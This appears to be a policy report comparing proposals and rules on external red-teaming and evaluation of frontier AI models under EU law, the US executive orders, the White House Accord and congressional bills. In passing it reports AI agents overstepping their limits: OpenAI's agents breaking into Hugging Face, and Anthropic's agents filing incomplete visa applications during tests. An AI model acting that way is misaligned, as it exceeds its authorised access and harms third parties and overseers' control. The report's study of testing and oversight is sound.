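The proposal divides the work among four parties. A developer supplies the model and commissions an organiser. The organiser recruits red teamers and validators and provides the system they use to access the model. Red teamers try to make the model produce unwanted output. Validators check that each attempt fell within the agreed context, decide whether the output was unwanted, and judge how serious it was.

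Rehse and colleagues write the reward for a red teamer's findings as a function, € = g(harm, novelty), which rises with both quantities. They do not specify it further. If an organiser paid a flat fee for every bad answer, testers would look for one trick that worked and keep repeating it. Something close to this happened in the published exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Paying more for novelty makes repeating a known trick almost worthless, so testers look for different weaknesses without being told to. Paying more for harm encourages them to look for output that could hurt somebody rather than rude jokes.

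The scheme would fail if red teamers judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. Rehse and colleagues found that developers' exercises often left this judgment to the tester. That matters less when everyone gets the same wage, but testers who are paid for success have a reason to call a harmless answer dangerous, so separate validators must judge. Validators are also needed because a sentence may be alarming in one setting and ordinary in another.

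The people who attack a model and the people who judge its answers should suit the context. A medical system needs doctors or medical scientists in both roles, while almost any user could test a chatbot meant for the general public. Rehse and colleagues noted that companies had already started to move from crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay, to experts in particular fields. They also thought testing could become a profitable trade, because many models resemble each other or share a common base, so a team that learns to break one can use the skill on the next.

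### Who would pay, and who would choose?

Rehse and colleagues wanted the developer to pay for the outside test, as companies pay for audits of their accounts. They argued that this was partly a matter of fairness, because a company that sells a risky product imposes costs on people who never bought it, and economists generally hold that whoever causes such costs should bear them. For start-ups and small firms that could not afford the test, Rehse and colleagues suggested cheaper capital or public money reserved for testing.

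The rest of the argument is that paying rewards for faults found by outside testers gives developers a reason to do better internal testing first. If the same outside team spent a month on each of two models and found 200 faults in one and 20 in the other, all equally serious and equally new, the developer of the weaker model would pay ten times as much in rewards. It could have saved most of that money by finding the faults itself. This addresses the common worry that companies will stop looking for faults once someone else has the job.

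The proposal also depends on internal testing. In the longer paper, the external test is in addition to the developer's own. This is easy to miss in the institute's press release, ZEW's *AI Act*, in which Johannes Walter says that companies should outsource red teaming to external evaluators, just as they hire financial auditors.

The plan shares a familiar weakness with auditing, because the developer under examination commissions the organiser. By the definitions used here, that is contracted testing, even if the organiser is legally separate. The payment rule makes the problem worse. Every fault that a validator confirms costs the client money, so an organiser that hopes to be hired again has a reason to recruit lenient validators. Rehse and colleagues worked out the red teamers' incentives carefully, but they said little about organisers except that they should be independent and have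 an incentive to check models truthfully and thoroughly. They did not explain where that incentive would come from. A public authority could supply it by choosing the organiser and billing the developer.

Rehse and colleagues were also cautious about making testing compulsory. They called it "conceivable" that independent testing would become mandatory before a model goes on the market. They thought the law might also require further tests at regular intervals afterwards, since developers keep modifying their models and may not notice what has changed. Yet the plan needs some compulsion to work, because a developer that expects to do badly would have to pay for every fault found and is the least likely to volunteer.

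### What happens to the results

The committee and the institute differ almost as much over how to report results as over who should test. CNPEN wanted results published on the day of release but set no format, so a developer could still choose what to describe and how. Rehse and colleagues proposed standard reports, which would let a regulator compare models, but they did not say that anyone outside the regulator should see the reports. Without access, researchers could not check them. A rule that required both publication on the day of release and a standard format would be stronger than either proposal, provided that it let testers withhold the details of attacks that still work.

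Neither proposal gives testers a say over a model's release. Under C8, a developer could publish very poor test results and release the model the same day.

In the table, "required" means that the body wanted the step to be compulsory.

| Body and subject | Date | Who tests | Optional or required | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNPEN, C5: known biases | June 2023 | The designers | Required | Yes, with the model |
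| CNPEN, C8: studies of emergent behaviour | June 2023 | The designers | Required | Unclear |
| CNPEN, C8: adversarial tests | June 2023 | Possibly an independent team | Optional | Yes, with the model |
| CNPEN, G7: open models under non-commercial licences | June 2023 | The designers | Required | Transparency required, but no rule on test results |
| ZEW (a research institute, not an official body): adversarial tests | April 2024 | An independent third party, as well as the developer | To be part of the EU's codes and standards; a legal duty before release is "conceivable" | Standard reports, but no rule on publication |

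## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act lets developers use only their own staff for the adversarial testing it requires, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 calls for outside evaluators as well. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test models itself and fine developers that refuse it access.

### How the law lost its independent experts

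In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the draft Act, which would have required developers of foundation models to assess them by appropriate methods. Parliament listed evaluation involving independent experts as one example but did not require it. The French ethics committee's opinion of the same month also mentioned outsiders without insisting on them.

Parliament then had to agree a text with the governments of the member states. The Act they adopted in 2024 dropped the independent experts from the developer's duties. *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reprints online, requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

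Article 55 does not specify who should carry out adversarial testing. The Act's "internal and/or external" wording comes from Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a developer must keep. One of the recitals, introductory paragraphs that help interpret the law but impose no duties, also allows internal or external testing, as appropriate.

### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for a risk that comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that significantly affects the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security. According to the European Commission, a model may pose such a risk because it is very capable or because it has a large effect on the market for other reasons.

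In practice, the computing power used in training mostly determines which models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications). The online compliance guide *GPAI models* gives the same threshold. This figure is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before the model is first used. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception.

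Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have a transition period, so a company can have different obligations for two of its models depending on when they were released.

### The Code's outside evaluators

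The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of detailed commitments based on Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these commitments in its chapter on safety and security. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Other developers must show compliance another way.

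Signatories of the Code promise that qualified "independent external evaluators" will test a model before release, in addition to the company's own staff. This promise applies separately to each systemic risk, including four that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Few evaluators know both virology and network security, so a developer will often need more than one evaluator.

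There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The developer must show three things:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk.
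- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would make the new model materially more dangerous.

This rule is sensible for a company that sells a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested, since it would be wasteful to hire biologists again to test a model that is less capable in biology. Its weakness is that a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference model without the Code's full assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer can then skip outside testing of the new model because it resembles one that outsiders may never have tested.

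The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must start the search early, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. If the search fails, the developer may still release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often companies can use this exception depends on who counts as qualified. The Code's criteria are expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a promise to protect trade secrets. These criteria leave much to judgement, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that they were still unsettled almost a year later. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was inviting experts to a workshop on how independent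 and qualified an external evaluator should be.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition does not mention payment itself, so a laboratory that earns a small part of its income from a developer might qualify, but one that depends on that developer's contracts should not. Because the developer appoints the evaluator, this is contracted testing under the definitions used in this report, even if the Code calls it independent.

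Under the Code, appointed evaluators should get much of what an internal team gets. Depending on the test, that can include the model's private reasoning, data on its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and engineering help, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. A developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, since it could otherwise learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

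### What the AI Office learns, and when

The developer describes all this in a report to the AI Office. It must attach any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators and whether their findings affected its decision. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify the exception. The evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. The developer publishes only a summary of its report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

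The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain the decision to release the model but need not contain the external evaluators' own reports, so the AI Office may not see their findings until three weeks after release.

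External evaluators cannot block a release. Signatories promise to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, but each developer writes and applies its own criteria. An evaluator's bad result is evidence to consider in that decision, and the AI Office can question a company that ignored it.

### Testing after release

The Code requires more access for outsiders once a model is on the market. Developers must then give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, any private reasoning it produces, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for judging applications. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt here too.

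These evaluators also get a safe harbour: the developer promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

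This exception, which the French committee's advice did not include, gives a developer an argument for delay whenever a finding is serious. The Code gives an evaluator who disagrees no right of appeal, and it does not say what an evaluator can do if a developer breaks its promise. The protection also covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, so a researcher who breaks the model through an ordinary account, without applying, cannot rely on it.

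Still, this is the closest EU rules come to independent testing. The evaluators can publish without the developer's consent after the delay, and the Code does not set their questions. But they become involved too late to influence the original release.

### How the clause changed, and who objected

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, gave the regulator a larger role than the final text does. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the draft's promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office named as one possible tester. In the final text, the AI Office receives the developer's report, but the clause on testing before release no longer names it as a tester. That clause is more exact in other respects, since an official can check a 20-day search, while "sufficient" was open to wide interpretation.

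The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The draft also said not to expect key performance indicators in the finished Code, so there is no numerical target for how much outside testing a company should arrange.

Developers were less supportive of outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum wanted each company to judge when outside assessment was appropriate, whereas the Code requires it unless the developer can justify an exception. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta objected to the Code as a whole, but the clause on outside evaluators is a good example of the Code going beyond the Act, which allows purely internal testing.

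The best reply to Meta is that Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art. If good practice now includes outside evaluation, a company that never seeks it may fall short of the Act, even though no article mentions outsiders. To use this argument against a company that had not signed, the Commission would have to prove that good practice does now include it.

Supporters of the clause pointed to gaps in companies' existing practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed outside evaluation and public summaries at a time when several companies had published no safety framework and many model cards left out safety evaluations. Campaigners have since measured developers against the clause. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the outside testing of eight developers' models, three of them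 Chinese companies, with the Code's requirements.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's list, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. That chapter includes the provisions on outside evaluators, so xAI has accepted a firmer commitment on outside evaluation than the one in its own framework.

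### When the Commission does the testing

The Commission can test a company's models even if the company has signed the Code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the board on which the member states sit. The office can do this when it suspects a breach of the rules and the developer's documents and answers are not enough to settle the matter. It can also do this to investigate systemic risk across the EU, even without a suspected breach.

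A scientific panel can prompt the second kind of investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* that it had appointed the panel's 60 members for two years. Under the rules published on EUR-Lex, members must be independent of every AI developer, and the Commission is to pay them for tasks the AI Office requests. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

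The Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to run an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. It does not have to reject an expert who has had such a contract. This gives it some flexibility, since many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

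Article 92 provides for access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The 2026 regulation specifies that the Commission may ask for access to the model's parameters and the computers that run it, and for any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported these broad powers of access when the rules were in draft, because it wanted rigorous evaluations by people independent of the developer.

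A developer that obstructs an evaluation or breaches its duties, including the duty to test, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or order its recall. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence initially suggests a breach.

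These powers are discretionary. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not require a release to wait for an evaluation. Unlike a medicine, a language model does not need a licence before it can be sold in the EU.

The table sets the three kinds of outside testing in the EU's rules against the decisions that any such arrangement has to settle.

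| Decision | Code: before release | Code: after release | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the test? | Evaluators whom the developer appoints | Evaluators who apply and whom the developer accepts | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Who chooses what to test? | The Code and the developer's own assessment set the risks | The evaluator | The Commission |
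| Who pays? | No rule on fees; the developer supplies computing power and support | No rule on fees; access is free | The Commission pays panel members |
| Who sees the results? | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality; evaluators control publication of their findings | The public, normally after 30 business days at most | The Commission, which must protect business secrets |
| Who can stop the release? | The developer | Too late for the first release | The Commission, under the Act's conditions |

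### What has happened since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, on safety and security, the Office asked specifically about independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received this set, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.

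The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. For certain other AI products, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but Mondaq describes the requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding and says that a company that ignores one can face the full Article 101 fine.

Reports also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq gives the same figure for separate requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more plausible, because few companies make models advanced enough for the safety duties to apply. Receiving either kind of request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken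 the law.

During the summer, OpenAI's agents acted outside the limits set for them, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. Asked about this on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Regnier also mentioned recalls, a power the Commission had not previously raised in public over particular incidents.

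The Commission is also building secure environments to test models on its own premises, so that it need not rely on what developers report, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The legal right to inspect a model's parameters is of limited use without a safe place to run the model and people who know how to attack it. The British institute had the staff and equipment first but still has no comparable legal right.

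### One model from training to recall

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a new flagship model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. It must notify the Commission. During training, it does not yet have to involve outsiders. Its own staff run quick, often automated tests at points the company has fixed in advance, such as each time the computing power used reaches a certain level.

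Before release, the company carries out a full assessment. The model beats every earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, so it does not qualify for the exception for similarly safe models. The company keeps a call for evaluators open for 20 business days. It finds a biosecurity laboratory, a cybersecurity firm and a group that studies loss of control, but nobody qualified to test for large-scale manipulation. The three evaluators then test the model for 20 business days. If testing starts only after the call closes, outside evaluation adds about eight weeks to the schedule, so the company has a strong reason to begin the search while the model is still in training.

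Internal staff test for all four risks. They are the only testers for manipulation, so the company has to leave a wider margin for error on that risk. Suppose the cybersecurity firm finds a jailbreak and the company repairs its safeguards. The company then reassesses the risk, decides that it is acceptable, releases the model and submits a report to the AI Office.

After release, a university team applies for access, gets the version with the fewest safeguards and discovers that the model is far more persuasive than the company believed. The team can normally publish within six weeks. Because the finding undermines the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, the company must revisit its report and repeat the parts of the assessment that no longer hold, which includes searching again for an outside evaluator for manipulation. Even without such a finding, the company would generally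 have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months for as long as the model was among the company's most capable models.

If the scientific panel thinks the company's response is too weak, it can alert the AI Office. Nobody outside the company can insist on a test before this point. After an alert, the Commission may appoint its own experts, demand the same access as the company's engineers, and in an extreme case order a recall.

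The same company could later release a smaller version without outside testing if its own staff confirmed that the model scored lower on every relevant benchmark. A competitor that had never signed the Code could release its flagship model after only internal adversarial testing, as long as it could convince the AI Office that this met the standard of Article 55.

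## How has the US federal government's position changed?

No US law lets federal officials demand a model and test it, as the European Commission can. Under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, government testers have needed the developer's agreement, but the risks they look for have changed. Biden's administration was interested in dangers ranging from biological weapons to discriminatory output, while the testing scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only cyberattacks and leaves the key decision to the head of an intelligence agency.

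### From promises to compulsory reports

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would adversarially test their models before release, looking for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. Each company chose its outside testers and published its own account of the results. The testing was therefore internal and contracted, and no official could compel it.

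Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, to report the results of their adversarial tests to the government. It did not require outside testers, so a company could comply using only its own employees. The public had no right to see the results.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave government staff access to the companies' major new models for testing before and after release. The arrangement was voluntary and covered only those two companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

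Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, so developers no longer had to tell the government anything about their own tests. They could still invite federal testers in. The institute stayed open, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. The next month CAISI found the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then fixed.

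### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. By then, officials were discussing whether to examine such models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would reportedly have made such examinations compulsory. A later draft proposed a voluntary scheme with 90 days of government access. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump was due to sign the order in late May but postponed it after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The order he signed on 2 June reduced the access period to 30 days.

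Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create two things. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shared the work. NIST, which houses CAISI, only had to be consulted.

They first had to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term further. It gives no computing power figure and no example of a task that a covered model could perform, so a developer cannot tell from the published text whether its model qualifies.

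These tests measure a model's capabilities, and nothing in Section 3 calls for attacking its safeguards. The results are therefore of limited help in deciding whether the public should have access to the model.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework, which would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
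3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before its public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. Section 3 does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming, and it expressly rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence or permit, so a developer could learn of a very bad result and still release the model immediately.

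The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own red teaming. Holding so much of this information in federal systems could also attract thieves.

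Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled", according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). He was only partly right, because Biden's order required companies to report on tests they had run themselves, whereas Trump's invites them to let the government examine the model. Trump's order therefore gives officials better evidence, but only from companies that choose to provide it.

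### One official, two jobs

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu's main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark left out attacks on the equipment that runs factories, a model that excelled at them could score below the threshold. The benchmark's designers would then be responsible for confirming that the model was not covered.

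The order is less clear about the director's role than this criticism suggests. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold, then adds that the NSA director shall make "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. Grammatically, that phrase refers to the threshold, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) takes it to mean the decision about which models qualify. If IAPS is right, several agencies set the standard together and the objection is weaker, though the NSA would still help write the test that its own director applies.

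Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement follows FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud computing services for its own use.

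This would take extra time and resources. Liu considers that manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Finding enough time may be harder. Under Europe's code of practice, 20 business days is suitable for most outside tests, which would take up nearly all of a 30-day window. The government would have to start earlier or persuade developers to allow more time, but industry has already objected to a draft with a 90-day window.

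The centres' independence is also limited. They would be independent of the developers, but they work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. A centre could probably correct a technical error in the benchmark without much trouble, but it would find it harder to tell its sponsor that the whole threshold was wrong.

The NSA also has its own interest in models that find software flaws. They are dangerous, but they are useful to an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign computer systems. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model can still test it honestly, but its interest in using the model is another reason to want someone else to check the result.

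### The secret framework

According to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The framework is voluntary and covers only cyberattacks. The White House decided to keep it secret. On 9 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump in a letter to publish it.

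Some secrecy is justified because a published benchmark would help a foreign government work out which attacks the United States can and cannot detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. She criticises how the order handles oversight of the results. It does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but Hickok notes that a developer's staff without security clearance may never learn how their own model performed.

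The government could publish the threshold for review and keep the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export controls worked this way for decades. Companies could tell from a published figure, such as encryption key length, whether the rules applied to their product, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capabilities. This would address much of the criticism with little loss of security, since developers would know when to expect a review without seeing the tests.

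De Mooy also doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice. In the eight weeks after Trump signed the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before its wider release. She thinks developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

Officials gain further influence from choosing the trusted partners, because the order sets no criteria for the choice, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could turn such powers against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors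 from using its technology, and the company sued. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for partners, which would at least show a rejected company which ones it had not met.

### The White House Accord

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a secret benchmark for hacking ability no longer seemed sufficient. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but not Microsoft, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

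Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, and put a board committee in charge of both. It also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

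The outsider can do this by testing the model or auditing the company's records, and the findings go to the board committee. The Accord uses the company's own intentions as the standard, so controls that were too weak from the start could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing.

Nobody can enforce the Accord's commitments. Trump called them "morally binding", and according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) he described the approach as "self-policing". The Accord may still have some legal effect in time. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. The signatories conceded that it might make sense to turn the commitments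 into law.

On 4 October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations on overseeing AI. Clayton has talked mostly about incidents. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, and he cited this as a reason to consider making companies report such events. He wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A reporting requirement would inform officials of failures after they happened, but would not require companies to test models before release.

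The Accord was given deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to examine a frontier developer before that first review.

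### Voluntary access and a narrower subject

The table sets out the federal measures since 2023. Only the second made anything compulsory, and what it required was a report.

| Measure | Who tests | Compulsory? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | The developer and outsiders it chooses | No | The developer, and the public through the developer's own reports |
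| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | The developer or outsiders it chooses | Reporting was compulsory for the largest models | The federal government |
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | No | The institute and the developer; no provision for the public |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies, with the NSA director deciding | No | The agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
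| White House Accord, September 2026 | The company's staff and an outside auditor or evaluator | No | The company's board committee |

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift since Biden from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. This is broadly right but slightly oversimplified. Biden's order also covered cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the benchmark in Trump's order measures a model's ability to carry out attacks rather than its resistance to them.

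In 2024 the federal testers belonged to a civilian standards body, which could examine a model for any danger the developer agreed to. In 2026 the decision went to the NSA and concerned hacking. The Accord then brought back some of the older concerns. Its signatories promised to monitor biological and chemical risks and the "alignment" of their models, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend, but the Accord left that work to the companies and the auditors they hire.

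### Bills that would require testing

Several members of Congress want to make outside testing compulsory. They disagree about whether the state should do it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would make the Department of Energy responsible for adversarial testing. Developers would have to submit models that exceeded a set amount of computing power for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has secure computers and scientists who understand at least some of the dangers. In mid-September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to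 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would use government-licensed private assessors. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released two days after Trump's June order. They later split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members of each party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order.

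Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers' practices and their response to risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). No federal measure since 2023 has tied outside assessment to such a power.

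The June draft describes the assessors' work in more detail. A large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it enough access to company materials. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough and whether the developer had followed it, and would report to CAISI. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

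This resembles the German proposal for a market in testing but improves on it by giving a public authority some control over the assessors. It has the same main weakness, because the developer still hires the organisation that judges it. The draft also protected verifiers from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, so their main incentive to be strict would have to be the risk of losing their licence.

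Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and campaigns for the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that competition will improve methods faster than a test written into law would. It also wants the government to be able to act earlier, because a power that applies only when catastrophe is imminent is of little use against a developer that ignores a verifier's warnings for a year.

Another proposed framework assumes that a new industry of private assessors will emerge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that private assessment may not be worth the trouble with only about five frontier developers to assess, and that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

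The same framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Unless CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release, developers could release models before the required testing was finished. The Great American AI Act draft would at least have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, with a director overseeing evaluations of American and foreign systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

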